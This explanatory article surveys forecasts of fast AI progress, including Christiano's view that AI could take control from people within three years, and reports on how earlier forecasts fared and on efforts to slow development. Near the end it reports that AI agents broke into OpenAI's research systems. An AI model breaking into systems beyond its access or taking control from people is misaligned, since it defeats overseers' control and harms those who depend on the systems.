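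Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and co-invented a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, predicted in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that progress would become much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best humans at almost everything. He also sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. He was speaking for himself, and he stressed that any probability is a subjective opinion because there is no reliable model and no comparable past event.

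The comparison with mathematics is limited because a computer can check a proof without training anything, whereas many ideas in AI research need a long and expensive test. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers adds a billion agents that are as good and as fast as its staff. It would then have about a million times as many researchers, making thinking 1,000 times as productive if λ is 0.5 and 16 times if it is 0.2. If experiments still took 10% of the original time, overall progress would be less than ten times as fast in either case.

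Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts go slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

Erdil's 2025 forecast was much slower, with a median of about 20 years until AI could do all the work that people can do remotely. One reason was that AI's speed advantage shrinks as tasks become more complex. Erdil estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that agents do. Another reason was that Erdil expected Nvidia's revenue growth to slow. Erdil calculated that if the revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach the value of all remote work in about eight years.

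Revenue growth at the leading AI companies has instead sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This counts against the expectation that AI's commercial growth would soon slow, although it is not the revenue Erdil extrapolated. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is less of a problem for Erdil, who considered a tenfold one unlikely.

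### How well earlier forecasts did

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did worst, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

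Todd's own forecast was also too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) that in less than a decade, agents might match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Its recent findings surprised many people who had expected a smaller speed-up.

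But Todd scored forecasts of things like revenue and benchmark results, which had been rising for years. A fast take-off would require the pace of progress to keep increasing. No one, including the forecasters who did best on existing trends, has shown that they can predict such an acceleration. Company leaders were among the most accurate forecasters, but they were also the group that overestimated progress.

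### Slowing down on purpose

The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, during METR's investigation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed.

A company can interrupt its own research, as OpenAI has done. On 20 July, after finding that agents had broken into its research systems, it shut down a service it used for training. It then paused for two weeks reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release.

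Restricting a single model had much less effect. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and allowed it to run only in more secure environments. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI examined. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.
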